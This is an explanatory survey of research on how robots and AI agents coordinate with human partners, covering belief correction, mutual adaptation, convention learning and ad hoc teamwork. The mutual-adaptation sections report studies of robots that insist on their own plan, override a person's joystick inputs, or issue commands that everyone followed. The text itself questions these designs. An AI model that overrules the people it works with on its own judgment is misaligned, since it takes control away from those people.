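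The researchers tested the method on people supervising a simulated Mars rover. The participants didn't know, for instance, that the rover had limited storage or that it had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. They had to say which of 30 actions were questionable while solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted.

| When the corrections arrived | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
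| --- | --- | --- |
| All before the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| At random points during the plan | 75% | 8.8 |
| When they became relevant (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Random timing worked poorly, which suggests that splitting up an explanation helps only if each part arrives when the observer can use it. Zakershahrak and colleagues analyzed data from only 94 of the 150 people they recruited, because they excluded anyone who missed either of the two random actions. The results show that well-timed corrections reduce false alarms, but they can't show whether such corrections also make people too willing to accept a real mistake, since anyone who accepted one was left out.

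The order of the corrections may also matter. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who wants to go shopping. Monica tells her that the car is ready and that the rain will soon stop, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday. By then Amy has been refining a plan that she has to abandon. The researchers also asked people to explain a changed building to someone trapped inside. The order people chose depended strongly on how much each fact would change the listener's plan, which suggests that listeners replan after every fact instead of waiting until they have heard them all.

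New participants then used a series of warnings to find a way out of a damaged plant. When the warnings came in the order the method had learned, 26 of 27 participants found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 when the order was random and 8 of 12 when the warnings began with the places nearest the start. The groups are small, and chance could easily explain the gap between the learned and random orders.

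### When the observer answers back

All these methods require the robot to know what the observer believes. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) uses a dialogue instead. The robot proposes its plan, along with any corrections to the observer's beliefs that it thinks are necessary. The observer can accept the plan, say that a correction is not new to her, say which step she thinks is impossible, or offer a shorter plan. The robot uses her reply to choose its next proposal.

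Suppose block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A. The robot proposes four steps: take A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A. The observer answers that one step, stacking B on A, is enough. The robot infers that she doesn't know it must be holding a block to stack it, so it tells her. She then suggests picking up B and stacking it. The robot replies that it can't pick up a block with another on top, and she accepts the four-step plan. She is still wrong about what taking one block off another requires, but neither notices until a later task depends on it.

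The observer's shorter plan might be the better one. She can propose it in the dialogue, but the robot can't learn from it. When the robot receives a shorter plan, it looks for why that plan fails in its own model and turns the reason into a correction to her model. If she proposes taking a lift that is missing from the robot's model, the robot proposes that she delete the lift from hers. The program that plays the observer in Ho and Tran's tests would agree, so the pair would take the stairs.

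Ho and Tran exclude such cases by assuming that the observer's model is an imperfect copy of the robot's. That is reasonable for a robot that knows its own joints better than its user does, but not for the two doctors, who would each spend the conversation correcting the other. In a fairer dialogue, the robot would treat a shorter plan as possible evidence against its own model. If the robot has planned without error, a shorter plan that works proves that its model is wrong, so trying the lift once would settle the question. Zakershahrak and colleagues mention in passing that an explanation can reveal such an error, but their method also corrects only the person.

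In Ho and Tran's tests on 12 planning problems, agreement took between one and seven rounds. Both parties were programs that told the truth and understood each other perfectly, but a person may doubt a correction, especially if she already suspects that the robot has a different goal. She can't check what the robot says about its own goal the way she can check whether a corridor is blocked.

### When the person has to act

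The supervisors and commanders in these experiments judged a robot's plan but didn't have to carry out any part of it. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested a joint task in which a person walked to one of four numbered stations and a software partner had to fetch the right tool and bring it to her. The partner had to infer which station she was heading for from her steps. They scored higher if they took fewer steps in total.

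One group never saw what the partner had inferred. A second always saw which stations the partner still thought possible, and a third could press a button to see this. The researchers recruited 313 people and analysed the results of 279, each of whom played four scenarios three times.

The information made no measurable difference to the number of steps. If it had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 97 per cent of the time. The groups also didn't differ significantly in speed, reported workload or satisfaction scores.

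According to the paper's subtitle, sharing beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration, but the evidence for this is written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the people who never saw the partner's beliefs, 36 per cent said its behaviour confused them. Of those who always saw them, 49 per cent described deliberately trying to steer it. But 45 per cent of the group with the button still found it inefficient or unresponsive. The comments suggest that some people felt they understood their partner better, though the satisfaction scores don't confirm that they enjoyed working with it more.

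Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have overloaded people at critical moments, though the workload scores show no evidence of this. A simpler explanation is that the display told people little they didn't know. About 65 per cent of participants across the three groups had worked out that the partner followed the direction of their steps, and people who already know this have little reason to walk differently after seeing the display. Fetch's correction, by contrast, changed which plan the observer thought best.

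The experiment in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* changed the machine's behaviour instead of using a display. A person and an AI system each moved through their own grid and scored only if both reached the same kind of goal. With 300 online workers, a system trained on a model of what people believe about its intentions scored significantly higher than one trained only on a model of how people behave. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that information about a partner's beliefs may be more useful for choosing the machine's actions than for showing to the partner.

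### When the facts are already shared

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the observer can plan as well as the robot, so she will see that the robot's plan is best once her beliefs are correct. The assumption is plausible for a four-step plan or a small map, where a person can compare the routes by eye. It fails for the two planners in Wall of Fire, who know the same facts and differ only in how far they look ahead.

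If the expert there used model reconciliation, it would compare its model with the novice's, find no differences, and conclude that the plan needs no explanation. By the definition, walking through the fire is already optimal in the novice's model. The novice would still step back, and more facts can't help because the novice isn't missing any.

Sreedharan and colleagues call this problem inferential asymmetry and list several remedies. The robot can let the person name the plan she expected and compare the two plans. It can simplify the problem, for example by explaining how to reach an intermediate goal. Or it can show her one example of the alternative she has in mind and what it would take to carry out.

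These remedies would probably work in Wall of Fire if the novice can follow a sequence of moves it is given. The expert could show it the six moves to the first coin, which lose 10 points in the fire and gain 100. The novice would only have to add up the points on that path and compare the total, 90, with the 0 it gets by staying out of the fire, which is far easier than searching for a path itself.

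Such a comparison shows only that the plan is better than the one the novice had in mind, while a complete explanation would show that it is the best of all. The comparison is often enough for coordination, because a partner has reason to go along with any plan that is better than what it would otherwise do.

The method takes more work when the outcome also depends on an opponent or on chance, because the robot must show what happens after each possible reply. With two possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 1,024 sequences to check, so a strong chess move may have no short explanation.

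A robot also has to work out why its plan looks wrong to a person, and the alternative she suggests is a useful clue. If her plan couldn't work in the real world, she probably has a false belief, and correcting it will help. If her plan would work but is worse than the robot's even by her own model, she has overlooked something, and the robot should show her the comparison. Predicting how much reasoning a person can follow is harder. Sreedharan and colleagues write that accurate models of people's reasoning limits are still far off, so for now the robot has to find out by asking.

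## A robot and a person who adapt to each other

A robot can also disagree with a person for a while to find out how she will respond. Suppose they are carrying a table out of a room. If the robot leaves facing the door, its sensor has a clear view of the doorway and the pair is less likely to hit anything. The person doesn't know this and prefers to turn the table the other way. When they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, designed a robot that keeps to the better plan while the person still seems likely to adopt it, and otherwise follows hers.

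### The bounded-memory model

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people in a fast-moving task react to recent events instead of working out the best joint plan. In their bounded-memory model, the person notes which plan the robot followed most often in the last few rounds. In the next round, she switches to that plan with probability α and otherwise keeps to her own. They call α her adaptability and assume it stays the same throughout the task. It is 1 for someone who switches at once and 0 for someone who never switches.

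The robot can't observe α, so it starts with equal probability on the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These probabilities don't change in rounds where the two agree. When they disagree, the low values become more likely if she keeps to her plan, and the high values become more likely if she switches. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it will learn about her. In the table task, it begins by turning the table its own way. It leads if she switches, and gives way once her refusals make a switch seem too unlikely.

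How long the robot should insist depends on the payoffs and on how likely the person is to switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better plan is worth 18, the worse plan is worth 10, and each round of disagreement subtracts 1. After each round of disagreement, the person switches for good with probability α. One more round of insisting gains 8 if she switches, so it is worthwhile if α is above 1/8.

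| Refusals so far | Probability that she never switches | Probability that she switches after the next round | Expected gain from that round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.115 | −0.08 |

The robot should therefore insist for three rounds and then give way. The chance that the person switches falls each round, so once insisting stops being worthwhile, it won't become worthwhile later. This policy gets her to switch to the robot's plan 69 per cent of the time and is worth 13.6 on average, compared with 10 for following her plan from the start. If the robot's plan were worth less than 2 more than hers, insisting for even one round would not be worthwhile.

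How the robot interprets the person's actions also depends on how many rounds it assumes she remembers. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people remember only one round. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot switched to each other's plan at the same time, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person then went back to her first plan, the robot inferred that she was adapting, because it had just been following that plan itself. When the assumed memory was three rounds, the robot could tell that she was returning to the plan she had wanted all along.

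### Who switched, and whom they trusted

The main experiment used data from 69 people recruited online, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started at an angle that made the worse plan look quicker, and the researchers kept only participants who preferred that plan. One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a robot that never switched to the participant's plan. A third group briefly swapped roles with the robot so that it could learn their preference, a method called cross-training.

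With the adaptive robot, 57 per cent of participants ended up using the better plan, compared with 26 per cent after cross-training. Everyone used it with the robot that never gave way, because they could not finish otherwise. But participants rated that robot as less trustworthy than the adaptive one, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They were about equally satisfied with both. Ratings of the adaptive robot were no worse than those of the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

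In their comments, participants explained the same surprising move in different ways. Several who switched suggested an excuse for the robot, such as "maybe the robot could not move backwards". Some who refused to switch when working with the robot that never gave way called it stubborn or incapable of adapting. None of them had been told about the sensor, so those who switched did so without knowing the robot's real reason.

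### What giving way costs

If the person will never switch, the pair can't carry out the better plan, so the robot loses nothing by dropping it. That changes when only the robot can move things. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot arm that a person directs with a joystick. The arm could ignore her and reach the better goal every time, so the researchers penalized it by up to 0.32 for each step in which it seemed to be pursuing a different goal from hers. Its reward was 11 for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for reaching the other.

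Each of 51 participants said which bottle they wanted to clear first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better one. Everyone did the task three times. Of the 16 participants who used the adaptive arm, 9 guided it to the better bottle in the final trial, and 12 did so at least once. Of the 17 who used an arm that helped them reach their own goal, 15 chose their original bottle every time. A third arm always went to the better bottle, whatever the joystick input.

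The adaptive arm scored 3.94 out of 5 for trust, significantly more than the arm that ignored people and not significantly different from the one that obeyed them. But the comparison with the arm that ignored people is not quite fair, because the researchers warned only the other two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The warning could have made disobedience easier to forgive.

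Seven of the 16 people with the adaptive arm still finished on the worse bottle, which the arm could have prevented by overruling them. Whether letting them do so was better than overruling them depends on the penalty for disagreement, which the designers have to choose. In simulations for his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) found that the arm always ignored the person when the penalty was below 0.32 and almost always obeyed when it was 0.45 or more. A modest change in a number that nobody has measured therefore determines whether the person or the arm is in charge. He suggests modelling the person's trust directly instead.

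A robot that gives way might make the person more willing to follow it next time. Nikolaidis tested this with 43 people who carried the table repeatedly. He expected that those who had refused to switch would trust the adaptive robot more over time and then become more likely to follow it. The results didn't support this. In another study, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Half of those who had switched in the first task also switched in the second, compared with 21 per cent of those who had refused. So a robot can learn something about a person's adaptability from an earlier task, but these studies provide no evidence that it can make her more adaptable by giving way.

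### Failing on purpose

In the bounded-memory model, a person either takes up the robot's whole plan or keeps her own. But she may learn about one of the robot's actions and still be wrong about another. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this partial learning as a repeated common-payoff game. The robot knows the true payoffs, and the person starts with mistaken ones. Each round, the robot acts and the person plays her best response according to her own beliefs. With probability α, she then learns the true payoffs for the action the robot has just taken, but nothing about its other actions.

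In their example, the two clear a table with two cups and two bottles. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin of cups off the table when it reaches for a bottle, or that it can't lift the farther bottle while it is full of water. The payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
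| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot stays idle** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot takes the nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot takes both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first she only clears the cups, whatever the robot does. The robot therefore does best in the first round by staying idle, but she learns nothing from that. If it tries to take both bottles, it fails and the pair scores 0, but she will probably empty the bottle next time.

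Over three rounds with α = 0.9, staying idle yields 6 objects. Taking the nearer bottle each time yields an expected 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and trying for both yields 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56. The robot should therefore fail on purpose in the first round. With only two rounds left, trying for both would yield 3.6 and staying idle would yield 4, so the person would learn too late to make up for the failed round. The person must also be likely to learn from the failure. If α were below about 0.63, the robot would do better to stay idle for all three rounds.

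Nikolaidis and colleagues prove a rule for cases where the robot can tell what the person has learned. Once she has learned the right response to one of its actions, the robot should never move on to a more rewarding action that she doesn't yet understand. If teaching her that action were worthwhile now, it would have been more worthwhile earlier, when more rounds were left to benefit from it. This rule makes the best policy quick to compute. When the robot has to guess what she has learned, the number of situations to consider triples with each action added to its options.

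They tested the method on 60 people at a university. The comparison robot assumed that one demonstration would teach a person everything about its abilities. It took the nearer bottle first, because that lowered the score less than failing completely, and then tried for both. But in one version of the test, six of the ten people who worked with this robot didn't realise that it couldn't lift a full bottle, and they left the water in. Teams whose robot allowed for partial learning scored 42 per cent more in that version. They scored 52 per cent more in another version, where the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next time.

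The gardener who feared burnt roots had a mistaken model that never changed, so his robot had to work around it. Here the robot can give up some reward to correct the person's mistake. Telling the person about the bin and the water before starting would sacrifice less reward, since a partner who understood and believed this could clear four objects every round, or 12 in all, but the game leaves out that option. In the experiment, people had more than the failure to learn from, because the experimenter told them that the robot had exceeded its torque limits and briefly explained what that meant.

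### Commands and reasons

Nikolaidis added speech to the table-carrying task in an experiment with 151 people. One robot could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", another could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and a third could only push. The speaking robots didn't always need to speak, because some people switched after a single disagreement.

| What the robot could do | Participants who switched to the better plan |
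| --- | --- |
| Push only | 60% |
| Push and say it thinks it knows best | 79% |
| Push and give commands | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative, and people trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one. The difference between 60 and 79 per cent could be chance. Nikolaidis concludes that the robot that claimed to know best didn't retain people's trust, but the test only failed to show that people trusted this robot as much as the silent one. It didn't show that they trusted it less.

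He then tried a more confident version, "I know the best way of doing the task", with 52 more people. Of these, 90 per cent switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79 per cent, and several still didn't believe the robot. Their doubt is understandable, because a robot with a bad plan could make the same claim. The robot didn't say in either version that it needed to see the door, so the experiment didn't test an explanation that corrects a specific belief. Nikolaidis contrasts the robot's statements with those of a car that says it is braking for an obstacle, which the driver can see.

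### If the robot is wrong

All these methods assume that the robot's plan is better. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) say that a robot that knows something its partner doesn't should maximise its own reward function, not hers. This makes sense in the table-clearing game because her payoffs are a mistaken version of the true ones. But a person may prefer a different plan because she has noticed something the robot hasn't, such as a wet floor on the side where she would have to walk backwards.

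The bounded-memory robot would interpret her refusal as low adaptability. It would eventually give way, which is the right result, but it would learn nothing about the floor and push for the same plan with its next partner. A better robot would treat her refusal as evidence about the plan as well as about her. Suppose it starts 80 per cent sure that its plan is better. It assumes that a person who knows the plan is worse will never switch, and that if the plan is better, her adaptability is equally likely to be any of the five values used before. The robot's confidence should fall to 67 per cent after one refusal and to 56 per cent after three.

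The experiments can't show how well people resist a robot that is wrong. The researchers decided which plan was better, and participants in the table and joystick tasks saw nothing that confirmed it. Everyone followed the robot that gave commands, and a robot with the worse plan might have persuaded them just as easily. A high rate of switching to the robot's plan is therefore a good result only if something other than the person's agreement has established that the robot is right.

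### Partners that both learn to adapt

The person in the bounded-memory model adapts by a fixed rule. A partner may instead have learned its own way of adapting, and two agents that both adjust can repeatedly fail to coordinate. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) address this in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* by training agents in stages. They use a version of Overcooked, a cooking video game, in which two players who can't talk must make one of several salads together. Each salad needs an ingredient from each player.

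Each first-stage player always makes the same salad. The researchers then train second-stage players with a variety of these partners, and the second-stage players learn to wait until their partner shows which salad it is making. Finally, the researchers train an agent with the players that wait, and it learns to choose first. Players from earlier stages don't keep learning while a new one trains, so the new player and its partners can't develop habits that only they share.

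The final agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time with eight adaptive partners it had never encountered, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best of four earlier methods. Agents trained by those earlier methods kept switching between recipes when their partner adapted to them, so the pair never settled on one.

The full version of the paper, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), shows that the choice of training partners matters more than the design of the agent. In tests where every partner could make every salad, the researchers' agent succeeded 82 per cent of the time with staged training and 63 per cent without it. Five other designs scored between 35 and 56 per cent with their original training and between 68 and 92 per cent with staged training. Two of those five, once given staged training, clearly beat the researchers' own design.

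By contrast, agents trained together from the start succeeded every time with their training partner, but less than 19 per cent of the time with agents from other training runs. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together. They apparently relied on signals that had nothing to do with the recipe and that only their training partner could interpret.

Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with their agent and with PACE, the strongest earlier method. They delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with the new agent and 52 per cent with PACE. Success tended to rise over the five episodes of a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also found the new agent more adaptive, even though it had mostly led in the simulations.

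These players only have to agree on a recipe, and neither has to persuade a partner who thinks its recipe is a mistake, so their task is easier in that respect than carrying the table. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, come closer to the table problem, because some of their conventions are worth more than others and some partners can follow only a few of them. They train an agent with both fixed and adaptive partners, and it learns to test which conventions a partner can follow and then steer the pair towards the best of these. They tested it only with small sets of conventions, and it is not yet known whether it would work with many overlapping ones.

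Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Staged training avoids the problem by assuming that one partner reasons a level deeper than the other, so one leads and the other waits. The researchers haven't yet modelled partners that reason as deeply as the final agent. Two copies of that agent might each commit to a different salad and expect the other to follow.

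## Estimating what an unfamiliar partner can do

The expert in Wall of Fire had to learn only how far ahead its partner looked, and the table-carrying robot had to learn only how readily a person would switch plans. But partners can differ in many other ways, such as what they can lift, which tools they can use or which arm joint has worn out. Three methods from 2026 let an agent infer such limits from behaviour that might otherwise look like a mistake. All three take the shared goal as given.

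### Joining a team of strangers

These methods belong to the study of ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation with a partner one has never trained or planned with. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a foreign park. Several strangers rush to help. They share a goal, but they don't know which of the others has a phone, can run fast or has had first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. A person with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor.

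Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for ad hoc teamwork. The tester takes a team that can do the task well enough and replaces one member, chosen at random, with the new agent. The tester repeats this with many teams and tasks, so an agent that works well only with copies of itself would do badly. The better of two agents is the one whose teams score more in total.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the field. The agents can't agree on anything in advance. The new agent can influence its teammates through its actions but can't reprogram them. All the agents share an objective, although some may have other aims that don't conflict with it. A common approach is to give the agent a list of "types", each a complete rule for how a teammate might act, and to update the probability of each type by Bayes' rule.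 Each type usually applies to only one task, but a physical limitation such as a bad back affects every task that involves lifting.

### Working out what a partner can't do

Suppose a household robot's human partner has left a dirty bowl on the couch. She may expect the robot to fetch it, or she may be unable to pick it up. The method in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* compares what she did with what she would have done in each case.

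In a simulated flat, a human and a robot share the goal of getting every object clean and into its proper room, and both know what each action costs. Handling a bowl costs 1 for the human and 4 for the robot, so in the lowest-cost plan the human would normally handle it herself. If she leaves it to the robot, she probably can't pick it up. A blanket costs 1 for either of them, so leaving it is much weaker evidence that she can't pick it up.

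The robot assumes its partner either has or lacks each of 20 capabilities, such as picking things up in the living room or going into the study. After each task, it draws 500 random combinations of these capabilities and works out the best joint plan for each. It keeps the combinations whose plans come close to what the pair did. If more than half of the combinations it has kept so far include a capability, it concludes that the partner has it. There are over a million possible combinations, so the 500 will rarely include the true one, but the majority can still be right about each capability.

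The robot then uses this estimate to plan the next task. A toothbrush is normally easier for the human to handle than for the robot. But if the robot has learned from the bowl task that she can't pick things up in the living room, it will fetch a toothbrush from there itself.

In simulations, the partner at first had to correct about 75 per cent of the robot's actions. After five tasks, the share fell below 5 per cent with a partner who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. With a more capable partner it fell below 30 per cent, and some of the remaining corrections were about the order of the work, not who should do it.

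The results were less clear in a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities. The robot learned to give its partner fewer impossible jobs, even in combinations of kitchen and recipe it hadn't tried. But two of the three kinds of partner kept correcting it about as often as before. Two cooks can often divide the work in several equally good ways, so even when they know what each can do, they still need a convention for choosing one, like the two drivers who had to pick a side of the road.

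People's capabilities were harder to estimate than those of simulated partners. The researchers recorded 225 games by 15 people, each played with some actions disabled. The players rarely followed the one plan that the method predicted for their capabilities, so it typically kept fewer than 10 combinations of capabilities per task and often couldn't update its estimate. An improved version, CE-CM-Div, computes up to 50 different plans for each combination and keeps the combination if any of them is close to what the player did. This reduced the share of capabilities it got wrong from 46–75 per cent, depending on the kind of partner, to 27–39 per cent.

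That is a large improvement, but the estimates were still poor. Someone who can't handle any of the three vegetables lacks three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed she could do everything would be wrong about 30 per cent of them. CE-CM-Div did only slightly better, at 29 per cent.

### Watching someone who already knows the partner

A newcomer can also learn about a partner by watching a colleague who has already adapted to it. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newcomer is a simulated robot that watches two others carry a rod or a beam. One of them, the partner, has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that turns slowly, and the other, the demonstrator, allows for it. The newcomer then takes the demonstrator's place and has to get the object past obstacles with the same partner.

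A newcomer that watches only the partner may not learn the partner's limit, because it sees what the partner did and not what the partner could have done. The demonstrator's actions help because the demonstrator would have acted differently with a healthy partner. Suppose two robots push a rod, whose rotation we ignore, towards a goal 20 degrees to the left. Two healthy robots would both push at 20 degrees. If the partner can't push further left than 15 degrees, the demonstrator pushes at 25 degrees to keep the rod on course.

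The rod still moves straight towards the goal, so its path shows no sign of a problem. The partner's push is only 5 degrees off, which could be an accident. But the demonstrator's push is equally far off, to correct for the partner's, and together they are fairly strong evidence of a problem. If a healthy robot is that far off one time in five, two healthy robots will both be that far off at the same moment only one time in 25.

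The newcomer has a list of possible limits. For each, it works out how likely both robots would have been to act as they did, assuming that they are noisily rational and that each takes the other's likely actions into account. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. With robot arms this takes too much computing, so neural networks trained on simulated examples estimate how well each limit fits. The table shows the percentage of 27 trials with obstacles that ended in success:

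| What the newcomer knew about the limit | Rod | Fixed arms | Arms on mobile bases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| An estimate from CE-CM-Div | 56 | 44 | 37 |
| An estimate from both robots' actions | 93 | 85 | 63 |
| The true limit | 96 | 89 | 70 |

A newcomer that only imitated the demonstrator failed all of these trials because the obstacles required movements it had never seen. Knowing the partner's limit still helped when the task changed.

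Ye and colleagues also tried leaving out the demonstrator's actions. With fixed arms, this roughly doubled the errors in the estimated limits, however many demonstrations the newcomer had watched. With the rod, it made a difference after one or two demonstrations but not after four, because by then the partner's own actions were enough.

The comparison with CE-CM-Div is not quite fair, because that method was designed for abilities such as chopping or carrying and looks only at the positions that result from the robots' actions. The simulation also favoured the newcomer, which interpreted the demonstrations with the same model of behaviour that had generated them. Real partners will fit the model less well, as the people in Overcooked did. And the demonstrator already knew the partner's limit. If it had wrongly believed that the partner's arm was damaged, it would have compensated anyway,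 and the newcomer might have reached the same wrong conclusion.

### Testing what a partner can follow

An agent can also act to find out what its partner can do. Two strangers who speak several languages might try a few before settling on one. A cook who joins a kitchen can fit in with the existing division of work or try out a better one in case the others can adapt. *ConventionPlay* trains agents to test their partners in this way when some conventions are more valuable than others.

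The first stage of training produces players that each stick to one convention. Followers then train with some of these players, so that each follower learns at least two conventions but never all of them. The final agent trains with both rigid players and followers. It can't tell at the start which kind of partner it has, so it learns to test its partner by trying valuable conventions first. An agent trained only with rigid players would learn to always adopt its partner's convention.

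Raw scores would be misleading here, because some partners can't follow the best convention. The researchers therefore measure coordination efficiency:

coordination efficiency = score with this partner / best possible score with this partner.

Suppose the conventions are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the partner knows only the last two. An agent's efficiency is 100 per cent if it settles on the convention worth 6 and 67 per cent if it settles on the one worth 4.

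The researchers used three games. In one, the players must choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In another, they must meet at a landmark, and in the third, they build an object with tools. These are the average efficiencies, in per cent, when every convention had a different value:

| | Rigid partners, best earlier method | Rigid partners, ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners, best earlier method | Adaptive partners, ConventionPlay |
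| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Same action** | 95 | 86 | 64 | 81 |
| **Landmark** | 88 | 97 | 75 | 91 |
| **Tools** | 61 | 63 | 18 | 67 |

The earlier methods did so badly in the tools game because each player kept waiting for the other to commit. When all conventions were worth the same, ConventionPlay had little advantage in two of the three games.

Probing wastes rounds if the partner turns out to be rigid. In the same-action game, the agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before it gave in to a partner stuck on the least valuable one, while most earlier methods did so within three. Even so, if the partner's action is worth 4 a round and a better one is worth 10, probing for three of 20 rounds is worthwhile when the chance that the partner will switch is above 12 per cent.

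The bet is worse if the agent has to guess which action the partner can switch to. ConventionPlay was also tested with hand-written followers, each of which knew only two of the game's eight actions and played one until it saw its partner play the other. With these followers, its efficiency was 51 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the best earlier method.

### A different goal or a missing limit

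Because these methods assume that the agents share a goal, they can mistake a difference in goals for a lack of ability. A housemate who hates washing up and one who can't reach the sink will both leave the dishes unwashed, and a robot that estimates capabilities would conclude that neither can wash them.

False beliefs would mislead the robot in the same way. The gardener who feared burnt roots wouldn't water a seedling that the robot had fed. If the robot attributed this to his capabilities, it would conclude that he can't water fed seedlings, and it would stop feeding them. That would improve the seedling's chances, even though the diagnosis is wrong. Telling him the truth about roots would help more, but the robot would have no reason to do so.

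The list of possible limits may also be incomplete. Mirsky and colleagues note that type-based methods usually assume the list contains a good description of the teammate. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour a wrong explanation, as it did for the observer who had never considered that its partner might see further.

For the fixed arms, Ye and colleagues' list contains 18 single restrictions and every pair of them. The method would still give a partner with three restrictions a diagnosis from this list, because the probabilities of the listed options always add up to one, even when they all fit badly. Adding every set of three would lengthen the list from 172 entries to 988.

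The household robot's method can at least reveal that something is missing. It keeps only combinations that come close to what happened, and sometimes none do. With people, this often happened because they chose a plan the method hadn't predicted, but a limit missing from the list could have the same effect. If an agent repeatedly fails to find a match, it could ask its partner to explain its behavior.

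Mirsky and colleagues describe another response, in which the agent starts from known types and adjusts them to fit the new teammate. This requires more observations, and the agent may get in its partner's way while collecting them.

### When both sides are guessing

In these methods, usually only one agent estimates what the other can do. The household robot's partner already knows what both of them can do and can overrule the robot, so the robot treats each correction as well informed. The newcomer that watched the demonstrator already knows how its partner chooses actions when it takes over. Mirsky and colleagues list working with teammates that also use ad hoc teamwork methods as an open problem.

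Two agents that are both waiting to see what the other can do may mislead each other. Suppose two robots have to move heavy boxes, and both can lift them. Each starts with a 30 per cent probability that the other can't, and assumes that an able partner would pick up a box in half of the rounds. After three rounds in which both only watch, each puts the probability that the other can't lift at 77 per cent. If one then starts to do all the lifting, the other has no reason to join in, so the first may never learn that its partner can lift.

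Stone and colleagues suggest that a player who joins a casual football game with strangers may do well to show her strengths early, for example by passing precisely or kicking with her left foot, so that the others learn how to use her. If each robot picked up one box at the start, neither would have to guess what the other can do.

Showing what one can do doesn't settle who should lead. The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* also tested agents with copies of themselves. In the same-action game with unequal values, the probing agent had an efficiency of 75 per cent with adaptive followers, compared with 59 per cent for SyKLRBR, an earlier method that also trains agents in levels. When each agent played with its own copy, the probing agent's efficiency was 60 per cent and SyKLRBR's was 92. Training an agent to lead followers evidently didn't prepare it to play with another leader. In the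 landmark game with unequal values, however, the two methods were about equally efficient with copies, at 65 and 64 per cent.

Biswas and colleagues analyse their cooking agents by recording when each player commits to a recipe and how far one is ahead of the other. They also look for patterns such as waiting, taking the initiative, following and signalling. Two equally able players need some way to divide these roles, and accurately estimating each other's abilities doesn't give them one.

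### When the partner is the stronger one

Stone and colleagues say that a good footballer will play in the centre of the field with weaker teammates but may look for a supporting role with stronger ones. Much of the early theory is about the agent that knows more. In *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013), one agent knows more about the environment than its teammate and tries to steer the teammate towards the best joint result.

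For example, Stone and colleagues (2010) describe a study in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine, and both want the highest total payout. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and can pull all three. The learner can pull only the two worse arms, and it chooses whichever has paid more on average so far.

Suppose the teacher's best arm pays 10 on average. A second arm pays 12 or 0 with equal probability, and a third always pays 4. If the learner got 0 from the variable arm on its first try, it will keep pulling the arm that pays 4. The teacher can pull the variable arm as a demonstration, which gives up 4 on average. Half the time the arm will pay 12, and the learner will go back to it and gain an average of 2 per pull. The demonstration therefore can't increase their combined expected payoff unless the learner has more than four pulls left.

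If the roles were reversed, the weaker agent would see its partner pull an inferior arm and might conclude that the partner couldn't reach the best one. The household robot would probably make a similar error. Suppose its partner leaves the bowl on the couch because she knows that guests are about to use it. The robot's model doesn't include the guests, so the robot would infer that she can't pick the bowl up.

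An agent can allow for a partner's greater physical strength more easily than for better foresight. A robot that can't lift a piano can still include "can lift a piano" among its partner's possible abilities and plan accordingly. But to consider a partner with better foresight, it would have to simulate plans that it can't find itself. For the same reason, the novice in Wall of Fire couldn't work out how far the expert could see.

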